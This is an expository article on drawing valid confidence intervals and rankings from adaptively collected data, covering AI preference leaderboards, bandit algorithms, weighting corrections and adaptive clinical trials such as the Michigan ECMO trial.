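# Valid statistical inference from adaptively sampled AI preference and evaluation data

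## How choosing comparisons by earlier results distorts a win rate

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, do a lot of work that can't be marked right or wrong, such as writing cover letters. Evaluators therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer, a method called pairwise comparison. The best-known collection of such votes comes from Arena, a public website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the voting works. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. The platform picks the pair, and it changes its sampling weights as models arrive and retire.

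A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins (the examples below ignore ties). Votes are slow and expensive to collect, so platforms rarely spread them evenly. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, list the usual motives: to settle close contests, to evaluate new models quickly, and to keep users happy by showing them good models. Adaptive sampling means choosing what to compare next based on earlier results. It can greatly reduce the number of votes needed, but it violates the ordinary win-rate calculation's assumption that earlier votes don't affect which comparisons come next.

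### Targets, intervals and scores

The win rate in a set of votes estimates a fixed target quantity, such as the probability that people prefer model A's answer to model B's over a stated population of prompts. The definition of the target does not change when the platform changes which pairs it shows. Evaluators often leave the target vague. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two measures need different confidence intervals, and a pair of models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

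A confidence interval is a range computed from the data to show how far off the estimate might be. Suppose a model wins 60 of 100 comparisons. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.049. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.60, from roughly 0.50 to 0.70. If the evaluator repeated the procedure many times with fresh votes, about 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the target. That proportion is called the coverage. The formula assumes that the evaluator decided on 100 comparisons beforehand and chose them without looking at the votes. Otherwise the interval can be in the wrong place or have the wrong width, and its true coverage can fall well below 95% without readers being able to tell from the reported numbers.

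With many models, evaluators usually want one ranking instead of a large table of win rates, and the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and a 1952 one by Bradley and Terry. Each competitor gets a single score. If A's score is a and B's is b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

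Equal scores give A a 0.5 probability of winning, and a gap of 1.1 in A's favor gives 0.75. The probability depends only on the gap, which is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. Leaderboards tend to stretch the scale so that a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026). Software fits the scores by finding the values at which every model's actual number of wins equals the number the formula predicts for the comparisons it played. Fang and colleagues point out that the standard analysis also assumes that the choice of whom to compare does not depend on the competitors' strength. Adaptive sampling deliberately violates this assumption.

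### Four ways in which results steer the data

Earlier results can influence which comparison comes next, when sampling stops, which figure is reported, and how much weight each pair carries when a ranking model does not fit the data. These effects do not all bias the win rate in the same direction.

The distortion caused by choosing the next comparison from earlier results is the least intuitive, but an example with at most two comparisons can show it. Suppose a model has a true win rate of 0.5 against some opponent. An evaluator compares them once, then compares them again with probability 0.8 if the model won and 0.2 if it lost. The evaluator then divides wins by comparisons. The table shows the six possible outcomes, with a last column for the correction explained further down.

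| First comparison | Second comparison | Probability | Sample average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | none | 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Win | win | 0.20 | 1 | 1.125 |
| Win | loss | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss | none | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss | win | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Loss | loss | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Weighted by probability, the possible sample averages give an expected value of 0.425, below the true win rate of 0.5. The expected average is 0.80 after a first win and 0.05 after a first loss. If the evaluator had tossed a fair coin to decide on the second comparison, regardless of the first result, those figures would have been 0.875 and 0.125, whose mean is 0.5. Letting the first result influence the decision lowers both figures, because a first win usually leads to a second comparison, which tends to pull the average down toward 0.5, while a first loss usually leads to no further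 comparison, which leaves the average at 0.

The model wins half of its first comparisons and half of its second ones, so pooling thousands of repetitions would give 0.75 wins for every 1.5 comparisons, which is still a win rate of 0.5. But each run's win rate is its wins divided by its own number of comparisons, and that number depends on how the run began. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that the bias is exactly minus the covariance between the sample average and the number of observations, divided by the expected number of observations. In the example that is −0.1125 / 1.5, or −0.075. If the evaluator instead looks again mostly after losses, with the 0.8 and the 0.2 swapped, the same formula gives an expected average of 0.575.

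In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that the downward bias holds for a broad class of rules that favour whatever has done well so far. Their example has two options and three rounds. Each option is tried once, and the third round goes to whichever did better, or to the first option if they tie. If both have a true success rate of 0.5, the expected observed rate for each is 0.4375. The bias need not cancel when the options are compared. If the true rates are 0.9 for the first option and 0.8 for the second, their formulas give expected observed rates of 0.864 and 0.792, so a gap of ten percentage points shrinks to about seven.

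The size of this bias in practice depends on the rule for choosing comparisons and on the amount of data, and an example with only two comparisons exaggerates it. In *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*, Bowden and Trippa (2015) studied trials that shift patients towards the treatment that seems to be working. They found that the bias was small and, under mild assumptions, never upward.

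Stopping early biases the win rate in the other direction, upward. In an example from Shin and colleagues, an evaluator keeps comparing until a model's first win and then stops. If the true win rate is 0.5, half of all runs end after one comparison with an observed win rate of 1, a quarter end after two with a rate of 1/2, an eighth end after three with a rate of 1/3, and so on. The expected observed win rate is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The stopping rule causes all of this bias, because earlier results didn't affect which comparisons were made. Real evaluators don't use so crude a rule, but collecting votes until the new model is clearly ahead is a rule of the same kind. E-processes are designed for this situation. They are running measures of evidence that remain valid however often an evaluator checks them.

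Reporting the best of several results also inflates the figure, even if each result is sound on its own. If ten models all have a true win rate of 0.5 and each gets 100 comparisons, fixed in advance, the highest observed rate will average about 0.58. This is the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of candidates. Real projects often sample the promising options more, stop when the leader looks safe and then report the leader. The published win rate can then be too high or too low, so Shin and colleagues warn against taking comfort from the downward bias alone.

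The weight given to each pair causes a different problem, which more data do not fix. It arises under misspecification, when no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces the real preferences. This can easily happen, because 129 models form 8,256 pairs and Bradley-Terry has only 128 free parameters to match all their win rates. Fang and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If all three pairs get equal numbers of votes, the fitted scores are equal. If the platform shows A against B far more often than the other two pairs, the fit roughly matches that pair's win rate at the expense of the others, and the ranking is A, C, B. If it shows B against C most often, the ranking is B, A, C. Even with unlimited honest votes, any of the three can finish first, depending only on how often each pair is shown.

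If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, the schedule would affect the precision of the scores but not the values they converge to, because one set of scores would fit every pair. When the model is wrong, those values can depend on how often each pair is compared, so Sargent and colleagues define their target as the scores that fit best when every pair counts equally. An uneven schedule fixed in advance would cause the same distortion as an adaptive one, but under adaptive sampling, early votes help determine the schedule and therefore influence what the ranking converges to.

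Fitted scores can rank players wrongly even without cycles. In an appendix to *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025), Tang, Wang and Jin construct five players of whom player 2 does at least as well as player 3 against every opponent, and beats player 3 directly 60% of the time. Only four of the ten possible pairs meet. Player 3 meets only the weakest player and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 meets a middling player and the strongest player, and loses to the strongest 99% of the time. With infinite data the fitted scores are 4.60 for player 3 and 0.89 for player 2, which imply that player 3 would beat player 2 98% of the time, although it actually loses 60% of their matches. With 10,000 simulated games the 90% confidence intervals for the two scores are far from overlapping, so a reader of that leaderboard would be confident in the wrong ranking.

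This example is artificial and deliberately extreme. Tang and colleagues also tested the Bradley-Terry model on real data, about 1.5 million Arena votes among 129 language models, and rejected it, as they did for seven other datasets, including chess and tennis. But the first version of their test had failed to reject it for Arena, and scores of the Bradley-Terry kind predicted the next Arena vote about as well as more flexible methods did. The misfit looks real but fairly small on average. It could still reorder neighbouring models on a crowded leaderboard, where the gaps between scores are also small.

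### Weighting by the inverse of the sampling probability

The usual remedy for steered comparisons is to count each observation at one over its sampling probability, meaning the probability, given everything seen so far, with which the evaluator chose it. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a version for surveys in 1952, and *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) calls inverse probability weighting standard for adaptive designs. For the two-comparison example the estimate is

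(Y1 + 1{sampled} Y2 / p) / 2

Here Y1 and Y2 are 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, 1{sampled} is 1 if the second comparison took place and 0 otherwise, and p is 0.8 after a first win and 0.2 after a first loss. The first comparison was certain to happen, so its weight is 1.

After a first loss, the second comparison takes place with probability 0.2, and its result is given a weight of five (1 / 0.2). Its expected contribution is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.5. After a first win, it is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.5. The expected contribution is the same whatever the first result, so the estimate's expected value is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5, which is the true win rate. The divisor also matters. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, attribute the absence of bias to dividing by the planned number of rounds, which is constant, whereas the ordinary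 average divides by the number of observations collected, which varies.

The unbiased estimates in the last column of the table vary widely. A loss followed by a win, which occurs in one run out of twenty, gives an estimated win rate of (0 + 1/0.2) / 2 = 2.5, even though a proportion cannot exceed 1. Because the estimate is zero in 45% of runs, it has to be too high in others to average out to the true win rate. Its standard deviation is 0.625, against about 0.43 for the plain average, and its mean squared error is roughly double, even when the plain average's bias is counted. For a single small evaluation, the biased estimate would usually be closer to the truth. Bowden and Trippa found the same problem in their trials, where a simple unbiased estimator had a large mean squared error.

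More data may not help enough if the probability of choosing some option keeps falling during the experiment, because the weights on that option's observations keep growing and a few of them can dominate the estimate. Hadad and colleagues simulated a two-stage experiment with a million observations per run and found that weighting removed the bias, but the estimates still did not follow the normal distribution that textbook confidence intervals rely on. Weighting alone is therefore not enough to get valid confidence intervals from bandit experiments, which send more data to the option that looks better.

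For a ranking, the same weights go into the Bradley-Terry fit. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the platform, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) divide each vote's term in the fit by the probability that its pair was chosen, so that the scores estimate what an even schedule would have produced. In the rock-paper-scissors case, each vote on a pair shown ten times as often gets a tenth of the weight, and the three models' scores are equal again. Weighting does not correct the bias from stopping or selective reporting. In the stop-at-the-first-win example, each comparison was made with probability one, so all the weights are one and the estimate still averages 0.69.

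The weighted estimate depends on having the right probabilities. The platform has to record them when it chooses each comparison, since they change with every vote and are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Suppose the log in the two-comparison example wrongly gave the chance of a second comparison after a loss as 0.4, when it was really 0.2. The weighted estimate would then average 0.4375, hardly better than the unweighted one.

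Every probability must also be above zero. If the evaluator never looks again after a loss, the weighted estimate averages 0.375, which is worse than the plain average's 0.40 under the same rule. Weighting cannot make up for votes that were never cast, so it could not fix the five-player example, in which six of the ten pairs never meet. Chiang and colleagues therefore require every pair's probability to stay above a positive minimum. A platform can guarantee this by setting an exploration rate, the share of choices it makes uniformly at random regardless of earlier results. At a rate of 10%, a vote on the pair least likely to be chosen counts at most ten times as much as it would under even sampling. A higher rate lowers that limit but leaves fewer votes for the close contests that made adaptive sampling attractive.

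## Bandit experiments: confidence intervals when the better option gets more data

In a bandit experiment, an algorithm picks one of several options in each round, receives a result called the reward, and uses the results so far to pick the next option. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts, so statisticians call the options arms. The algorithm is designed to pick the best arm in most rounds. Its regret is the reward it loses by picking the others.

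Comparisons of AI models fit this format if each pair of models is an arm. Suppose three new models each face the same reference model. The reward is 1 if the new model wins the vote and 0 if it loses, so an arm's mean reward is that model's win rate against the reference. A developer looking for the best new model would use the algorithm to collect more votes on the one with the most wins. Afterwards, the developer would also want confidence intervals for the win rates and the differences between them.

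Four algorithms come up repeatedly. Greedy picks the arm with the highest average so far. Epsilon-greedy does the same, except that it picks at random in a small share of rounds, called the exploration rate. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and pick the arm with the highest total. In the standard version, UCB1, the bonus is √(2 log t / n) in round t for an arm with n observations. Thompson sampling picks each arm with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best arm, given the data so far.

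### Bias in both directions

Nie and colleagues proved that the arms' sample averages are biased downward if the algorithm meets two conditions. The first, which they call Exploit, is that when the algorithm picks an arm, it would still pick that arm if the arm's average were higher and everything else stayed the same. The second is that when the algorithm passes over an arm, that arm's results don't affect which other arm it picks. Greedy, epsilon-greedy and the upper-confidence-bound algorithm lil'UCB all meet both conditions. With only two arms, the first condition is enough.

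In their simulations, where rewards had a standard deviation of 1, the bias was between −0.25 and −0.37 after 8 to 40 rounds. It almost disappeared in long experiments with epsilon-greedy sampling, but was still about −0.2 after 1,000 rounds with greedy sampling, which may never return to an arm whose early rewards were low.

That theorem covers an arm and a finishing time that the analyst fixed in advance. Shin and colleagues dropped both restrictions. They imagine a table of every result that each arm would give if tried, and ask what happens when one entry rises. Extra rounds for that arm bias its average downward, while an earlier stop or a better chance of being reported biases it upward. When several of these happen together, the quantity to look at is

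1{arm reported} / (number of observations of the arm)

The reported average is biased upward if raising one of the arm's results can never lower this ratio, and downward if doing so can never raise the ratio.

For lil'UCB, this rule determines the direction of the bias. The algorithm favours promising arms, stops once one arm has had many more rounds than all the others together, and reports that arm. Shin and colleagues proved that the reported average is always biased upward, so the upward bias from stopping and choosing outweighs the downward bias from sampling. In their simulations, the bias grew with the best arm's lead because the algorithm stopped after fewer observations. A model that wins its trial easily may therefore have a more inflated win rate than one that wins narrowly.

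They also simulated a test that alternates between two arms and stops when the first is significantly ahead. The first arm's average was too high and the second's too low, so the estimated gap between them was too large.

### Why a tie breaks the usual interval

In a two-stage example from Hadad and colleagues, bias doesn't shrink faster than the standard error, so it can still matter in a large experiment. Both arms have normally distributed rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the first T rounds, the experimenter picks between them with equal probability. In each of the next T rounds, whichever arm is ahead has a 0.9 probability of being picked.

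The first half of the experiment supplies about 0.5T of the first arm's observations, out of a final 1.4T if the arm is ahead at that point and 0.6T if it is behind. Later data therefore dilute a lucky start more than an unlucky one, which produces a bias of about −0.19/√T. The standard error under an even split would be 1/√T, so the bias is about a fifth of a standard error whether T is a thousand or a million.

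Even when the better arm gets more data, the ordinary 95% interval for one arm still contains the true mean 95% of the time in large samples. The misses are slightly uneven, with about 2.8% of intervals entirely below the true mean and 2.2% entirely above it. This imbalance matters if a developer only asks whether a model clears some threshold, because that is a one-sided test.

Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, showed that two-sided intervals can fail too. They studied algorithms that update only between batches of observations, and estimated the margin, the difference between two arms' true means. The usual estimate, the difference between the two sample averages, follows a normal distribution in large samples only if the share of rounds each arm ends up with is predictable before the experiment begins.

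When one arm is better, a large first batch shows which one, and the algorithm settles on nearly the same allocation each time the experiment is repeated. When the arms are equally good, any first-batch lead is noise. Thompson sampling uses that lead to set the selection probability for the second batch, so the probability keeps varying between repetitions however large the batches are. An unusually large lead produces the most lopsided second batch, with few new observations of the trailing arm to correct the mistake. Large errors therefore persist more often than they would under a normal distribution.

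Exact ties are rare, but a small margin behaves like a tie until the experiment is big enough to detect it. In simulations with 25 batches, Zhang and colleagues found coverage below 95% whenever the margin was small relative to the noise. They also note that for any batch size, the normal approximation is poor at some non-zero margin. Models next to each other on a crowded leaderboard are likely to have margins this small, and people most want intervals for those gaps.

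### Estimating batch by batch

The repair that Zhang and colleagues propose is to compute the difference separately in each batch, standardise it there, and only then combine the batches. To test whether the true difference is c, with B batches of n observations each, they compute

Z = (1/√B) × Σ √(N₁N₀/n) × (D − c) / σ

The sum is over the batches. In each batch, D is the difference between the two arms' average rewards, and N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of observations of each arm. The standard deviation of a single reward is σ.

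This works because the algorithm sets its selection probability before each batch begins, so results within the batch can't affect its sampling. Each standardised difference is then approximately standard normal, whatever the probability was. Earlier batches affect later ones only through that probability, and the standardisation cancels its effect.

In an example with two batches of 100 votes and σ = 0.5, the first batch splits 50–50 between the options and shows a difference of 0.10, and the second splits 90–10 and shows 0.20. The standardised differences are 5 × 0.10/0.5 = 1.0 and 3 × 0.20/0.5 = 1.2. Combined, they give 2.2/√2 = 1.56, which is below the usual cutoff of 1.96. The values of c that the test doesn't reject form the interval 0.14 ± 0.17. The ordinary formula applied to all 200 votes pooled would give ± 0.15, so the valid interval is about 15% wider in this example.

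The method also remains valid under some kinds of drift. If prompts get harder and every model's win rate falls by the same amount between batches, the difference between the models' win rates within each batch stays the same. Pooling the batches would bias the comparison, because the favoured arm collects more of its votes in later batches, when win rates are lower.

The theory assumes a fixed number of large batches, with both arms appearing in each one. An arm's selection probability may shrink as batches grow, but more slowly than 1/n, where n is the batch size. The theory also assumes equal noise in both arms. Votes satisfy this only roughly, because their variance depends on the win rate and is 0.25 at 50% and 0.21 at 70%.

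### Weighting when the algorithm updates after every vote

If the algorithm updates after each vote, every batch contains a single observation and there is no difference to compute. Hadad and colleagues start instead from a score for each round. For a given arm it is

score = m + 1{chosen} × (Y − m) / e

Here e is the arm's sampling probability in that round, Y is the reward, and m is a guess at the arm's mean based only on earlier rounds. If the algorithm doesn't choose the arm, the score is m. If it does, the score is m plus the prediction error, Y − m, divided by e. The expected score is m + e × (μ − m)/e = μ, the true mean, so even a bad guess causes no bias. This method is called augmented inverse probability weighting, and setting m to zero gives the plain weighting from the previous section.

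A good guess m reduces the variance. Suppose a model's true win rate is 0.6 and e is 0.1. With m = 0, the variance of one score is 5.64. A slightly wrong guess of m = 0.5 lowers it to 2.49, and a perfect guess of m = 0.6 lowers it only a little further, to 2.40. The remaining variance comes from dividing by e, and no guess can remove it.

The second step deals with that part. Instead of averaging the scores equally, Hadad and colleagues give the score in round t its own weight:

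estimate = Σ hₜ × scoreₜ / Σ hₜ

A score's variance grows roughly as 1/e, where e is the arm's probability of being selected. Variance-stabilising weights offset this growth. The simplest choice is h = √e, which makes a score's contribution to the variance about h²/e = 1 whether the arm had a 50% or a 1% chance of selection. A more elaborate version forecasts future sampling probabilities to decide how much of the total variance each round should contribute, which narrows the interval.

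The effect on the confidence interval's width can be large. Suppose an arm with a true win rate of 0.5 is sampled with probability 0.5 for 500 rounds and 0.01 for the next 500, and the guess m is accurate throughout.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | ± 0.06 |
| Plain inverse weighting | ± 0.31 |
| Augmented scores, equal weights | ± 0.22 |
| Augmented scores, weights √e | ± 0.08 |

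The ordinary average gives the narrowest interval, but its formula doesn't account for the possibility that early luck produced the schedule. The stabilised version's interval is about a quarter wider in this example. The stabilised estimate is also not exactly unbiased, because its weights depend on earlier results, but the bias disappears in large samples.

### The martingale central limit theorem

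The textbook central limit theorem, which justifies the 1.96 in a confidence interval, needs independent observations, but there is a version for martingales that doesn't. A martingale is a running total whose next step averages zero given everything so far, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The weighted errors h × (score − μ) are the steps of a martingale because h, m and e are fixed before the vote, and the score averages μ given everything before the vote.

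Two further conditions make the total approximately normal. No small group of steps may dominate it, and the variances of the steps, each calculated given the history before it, must add up to something predictable. Hadad and colleagues call the second condition the most delicate. Given the history, the variance of a score is

(V + (1 − e)(m − μ)²) / e

where V is the variance of the reward. With equal weights, the total therefore depends on the sum of 1/e over the whole experiment. In a tie that sum depends on which arm had the lucky start, so the condition fails for the same reason that the ordinary estimate does. With h = √e, the factor 1/e cancels and each step contributes V + (1 − e)(m − μ)². This settles down if the guesses converge to the true mean or the sampling probabilities converge.

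The method also assumes that rewards are not too extreme, which always holds for votes of 0 or 1. The guesses must stay bounded and converge to some value, even if that value is wrong. The experimenter must know every sampling probability, and each must be above zero. Under these assumptions, the 95% interval is the estimate ± 1.96 × √(Σ h²(score − estimate)²) / Σ h.

In one set of simulations, Hadad and colleagues used three arms with the same reward distribution, uniform between −2 and 2. Thompson sampling chose the arm in each round, with every arm having at least a 1% chance of being chosen. The standardised estimates were not normally distributed with equal weights or with weights proportional to the assignment probability e, which behave much like the ordinary average. Variance-stabilising weights corrected the distribution. Even in simulations of 100,000 rounds with no difference between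 the arms, the ordinary average and the equally weighted scores were still visibly non-normal.

Another design had five arms with means from 1 to 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Thompson sampling used 100 initial observations and then 50 batches of 30. For the best arm, even the ordinary average had little bias and correct coverage, because that arm received nearly all the data. The weights helped with the worst arm, whose late observations were rare and noisy. In longer experiments, every method also reached roughly correct coverage for the best arm. Problems appeared in estimates of the gap between the best and worst arms, because those estimates include the uncertainty about the worst arm. A developer may not need these corrections to estimate only the winner's rate, but probably does need them to publish how far behind the loser was.

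W-decorrelation, an older correction that adjusts the ordinary average, also achieved correct coverage but with much higher variance. Hadad and colleagues do not guarantee that their own intervals are as narrow as possible.

### Where the corrections stop working

Small samples are the most common limitation. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on batches of 25, keeping each arm's selection probability between 0.1 and 0.9. When the arms were equally good, the variance-stabilised method declared a difference too often in experiments of up to roughly 300 observations, and the batch-wise test was more reliable. From 500 observations on, the variance-stabilised method had the correct error rate and, as long as the rewards did not drift, detected real differences slightly more often than the batch-wise test. Bounds that hold at any sample size avoid the normal approximation, but they had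 much less power in the same tests.

Point estimates can also get worse after correction. In the epsilon-greedy experiments of Nie and colleagues, which ran for 8 to 40 rounds, plain inverse weighting had 2.4 to 4 times the mean squared error of the uncorrected average. Taking two observations each round, one to guide the algorithm's choices and one for estimation, raised mean squared error by 23% to 35%. Their method, which fits the arm means by maximum likelihood while conditioning on the algorithm's choices, cut mean squared error by 6% to 48% and left 2% to 9% of the original bias. The analyst has to know the algorithm and add random noise to its decisions during data collection, so the method can't be used on data that has already been collected.

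Inference is harder when sampling probabilities fall towards zero. With weights of √e, the normal approximation still holds if the probabilities fall more slowly than 1/t. At exactly 1/t, an arm would be sampled only about 7.5 times on average in the first 1,000 rounds, compared with about 62 times at 1/√t. Algorithms with very low regret don't meet this condition, because they try a clearly inferior arm only about log t times. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) also notes that the assumptions of Hadad and colleagues rule out some bandit algorithms. A fixed exploration rate avoids the problem by keeping the probabilities from falling towards zero.

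Deterministic algorithms leave nothing to weight. UCB1 picks the highest total with certainty, so the sampling probability is one for that arm and zero for the rest. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated the bias for this case instead. When K arms tie for best, the expected error in standard-error units is approximately

−(1 − 1/K) × σ / √(2 log T)

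after T rounds. For two tied models with win rates of 0.5, that comes to about 6% of a standard error after 10,000 votes and still nearly 5% after a million. The bias is small but remarkably persistent. As in the two-stage example, its main effect cancels in two-sided tests and remains in one-sided ones. Wang and colleagues suggest using the formula to correct the estimate, and they show that an algorithm which explores more has less bias and more regret.

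They also class UCB1 as stable, meaning that its allocation becomes predictable even when arms are tied, whereas Zhang and colleagues list upper-confidence-bound algorithms among those that make the ordinary interval invalid. The two results concern different set-ups. UCB1 updates after every observation, so a tied arm that has been sampled less gets a larger uncertainty bonus and is soon sampled again. Zhang and colleagues studied a version with a few very large batches, which assigns thousands of observations to the early leader before the next update. An evaluator therefore needs to know both which algorithm was used and how often it updated.

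None of these normal intervals allows for stopping the experiment when the result looks good. Hadad and colleagues leave random stopping and drifting rewards as open problems. Confidence sequences do allow such stopping, and *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) cites versions for adaptive experiments, including ones where the target changes over time.

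### When the algorithm's own model is wrong

More recent work considers other targets and questions whether the algorithm stabilizes at all. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* studies the augmented scores, treating the outcomes as fixed and the algorithm's random choices as the only source of randomness. Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, estimate the average reward that the bandit itself obtains. They fit a simulator to the data, rerun the algorithm in it, and include the uncertainty about the simulator in the interval. Unlike a model's win rate, this average reward depends on the algorithm. A company that routes each user's prompt to whichever model seems best would want to know it.

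Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, study algorithms that use some information, the context, to choose between options. In model evaluation, the context could be a prompt's topic and length. LinUCB, a popular algorithm, assumes that the expected reward is a linear function of the context and adds an uncertainty bonus. Real preferences needn't be linear, since a model might do well on short and very long prompts but badly on those in between.

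Guo and Xu show that under this kind of misspecification, LinUCB's choice probabilities may never settle. They give examples in which algorithms oscillate, or converge to different rules in different runs of the same experiment. The estimates then need not be normally distributed, even with unlimited data, and a second team repeating the experiment could get a different answer.

The estimator targets a quantity that doesn't depend on the algorithm, such as the straight line that best approximates a model's win rate over the whole population of prompts. It fits the line with inverse probability weights, which keep the errors a martingale even though the line is only an approximation. The variance must also stabilize, so normality depends on the choice probabilities converging. In simulations, the intervals had reliable coverage and were at least as efficient as those from existing methods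 in the one setting where those methods apply.

For the choice probabilities to converge, Guo and Xu require that the algorithm bases them on statistics that converge, and that the rule turning those statistics into probabilities has no jump at the limit. This also explains the trouble with ties. Two tied arms have an observed difference that converges to zero, and zero is exactly where greedy jumps from one arm to the other. Boltzmann sampling, one of the smoother rules they recommend, has no such jump. With two arms it chooses the first with probability

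1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ))

where e is the base of natural logarithms, d is the first arm's observed lead, and τ, the temperature, sets how gradual the rule is. In a tie the probability converges to one half, the allocation becomes predictable, and even ordinary averages are approximately normal in large samples. But if one model wins 60% of its votes and the other 50%, a temperature of 0.1 keeps sending about 27% of votes to the weaker model however much data comes in.

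## Adaptive clinical trials: repeated looks, early stopping and shifting allocation

Doctors had to analyse adaptively collected data long before AI evaluators did. In the early 1980s, a team at the University of Michigan wanted to test extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to a newborn's blood outside the body. For years, 80% or more of infants with the most severe form of lung failure had died on conventional treatment, which made it hard to justify giving it to half the patients for comparison. The trial, reported in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985), therefore used randomised play-the-winner, a design that shifts allocation towards the treatment that is doing better.

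The rule works like drawing from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. The doctors draw a ball, give the infant that treatment and put the ball back. If the infant survives, they add another ball for that treatment, and if the infant dies, they add one for the other. The first infant got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died, so the urn now held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next ten infants all got ECMO and survived, bringing the totals to eleven infants on ECMO and one on conventional treatment.

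### Four p-values from twelve infants

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least this favourable to ECMO if the treatments were equally good. Under that assumption, the second infant would have died on either treatment and the other eleven would have survived on either, so only the treatment assignments are random. The p-value therefore depends on how the analyst models the assignment process.

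| Assumed allocation | Number on each treatment taken as given? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | No | 0.001 |
| The urn | No | 0.051 |
| Every infant equally likely to be the one on conventional treatment | Yes | 0.083 |
| The urn | Yes | 0.62 |

*On Inferences from Wei Biased Coin Design for Clinical-Trials* (Begg, 1990) responds to the statistician L. J. Wei, who had calculated the 0.051 and contrasted it with the 0.001 that comes from ignoring the design. Wei's figure is the total probability of the two histories that put all eleven survivors on ECMO. Either only the second infant gets conventional treatment, which has probability 1/26, or every infant gets ECMO, which has probability 1/78.

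Begg pointed out that a more standard analysis also takes as given that exactly one infant got conventional treatment. If each of the twelve was equally likely to be that infant, the p-value is 1/12, or 0.083. Using the urn's real probabilities raises it to 0.62. If the infant who dies is on ECMO, the urn gains a ball for conventional treatment, and later infants become more likely to get that treatment. So when only one infant gets conventional treatment, it is usually the one who dies, whether or not ECMO works.

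The arithmetic is right in all four cases, but the analysts disagree about which hypothetical repetitions of the trial to compare the real one with. *Statistical Inference with Data-Dependent Treatment Allocation Rules* (Wei, Smythe and colleagues, 1990) concluded that analysts should not ignore the design, and that in small and moderate trials exact methods work much better without the extra conditioning. Bayesians avoid the dispute because the allocation rule cancels out of their calculation. With uniform priors on both survival rates, the probability that ECMO is better is about 0.99, but because only one infant received conventional treatment, that number depends heavily on the prior.

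Bartlett and colleagues later thought that starting the urn with three balls of each kind might have been better, which would probably have put several early infants on each treatment. A later trial in Boston randomised its first 19 infants in balanced blocks. All nine on ECMO survived, compared with six of ten on conventional treatment. Elbourne et al. (2002), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infant*, pooled these two trials with two conventionally randomised ones and found that ECMO cut the risk of death by more than half (relative risk 0.44, 95% interval 0.31 to 0.61). The Michigan doctors were right about ECMO, although their own trial was weak evidence for it.

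### Repeated looks and stopping boundaries

Most adaptive trials keep the allocation even and use early results only to decide when to stop. Suppose researchers test all the data collected so far each time another 20% of the patients have results, and declare a difference the first time p falls below 0.05. If the treatments are equally good, the chance of a false positive is 5% at the first look, but it rises to 8.3% by the second, 10.7% by the third, 12.6% by the fourth and 14.2% by the fifth. With five separate experiments, the chance of at least one false positive would be 22.6%. Repeated looks raise the chance less because each one reuses the earlier data, but 20 looks still give about 25%, and with no limit on the number of looks a false positive eventually becomes certain.

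Group-sequential designs deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Researchers calculate a test statistic Z, the estimated difference divided by its standard error, and stop if Z is further from zero than a threshold chosen to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. Testing after every patient would allow slightly earlier stopping, but according to lecture notes from LTCC, a London centre that teaches graduate mathematics, testing after groups often gives most of the same benefit.

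Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look, which for five looks is 2.413. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that starts very high and falls:

threshold at look k = 2.040 × √(5/k)

For example, suppose an evaluator collects up to 500 votes and tests after every 100 whether a model's win rate differs from 50%.

| Votes | Pocock threshold | Win rate needed | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | Win rate needed |
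|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.41 | 62.1% | 4.56 | 72.8% |
| 200 | 2.41 | 58.5% | 3.23 | 61.4% |
| 300 | 2.41 | 57.0% | 2.63 | 57.6% |
| 400 | 2.41 | 56.0% | 2.28 | 55.7% |
| 500 | 2.41 | 55.4% | 2.04 | 54.6% |

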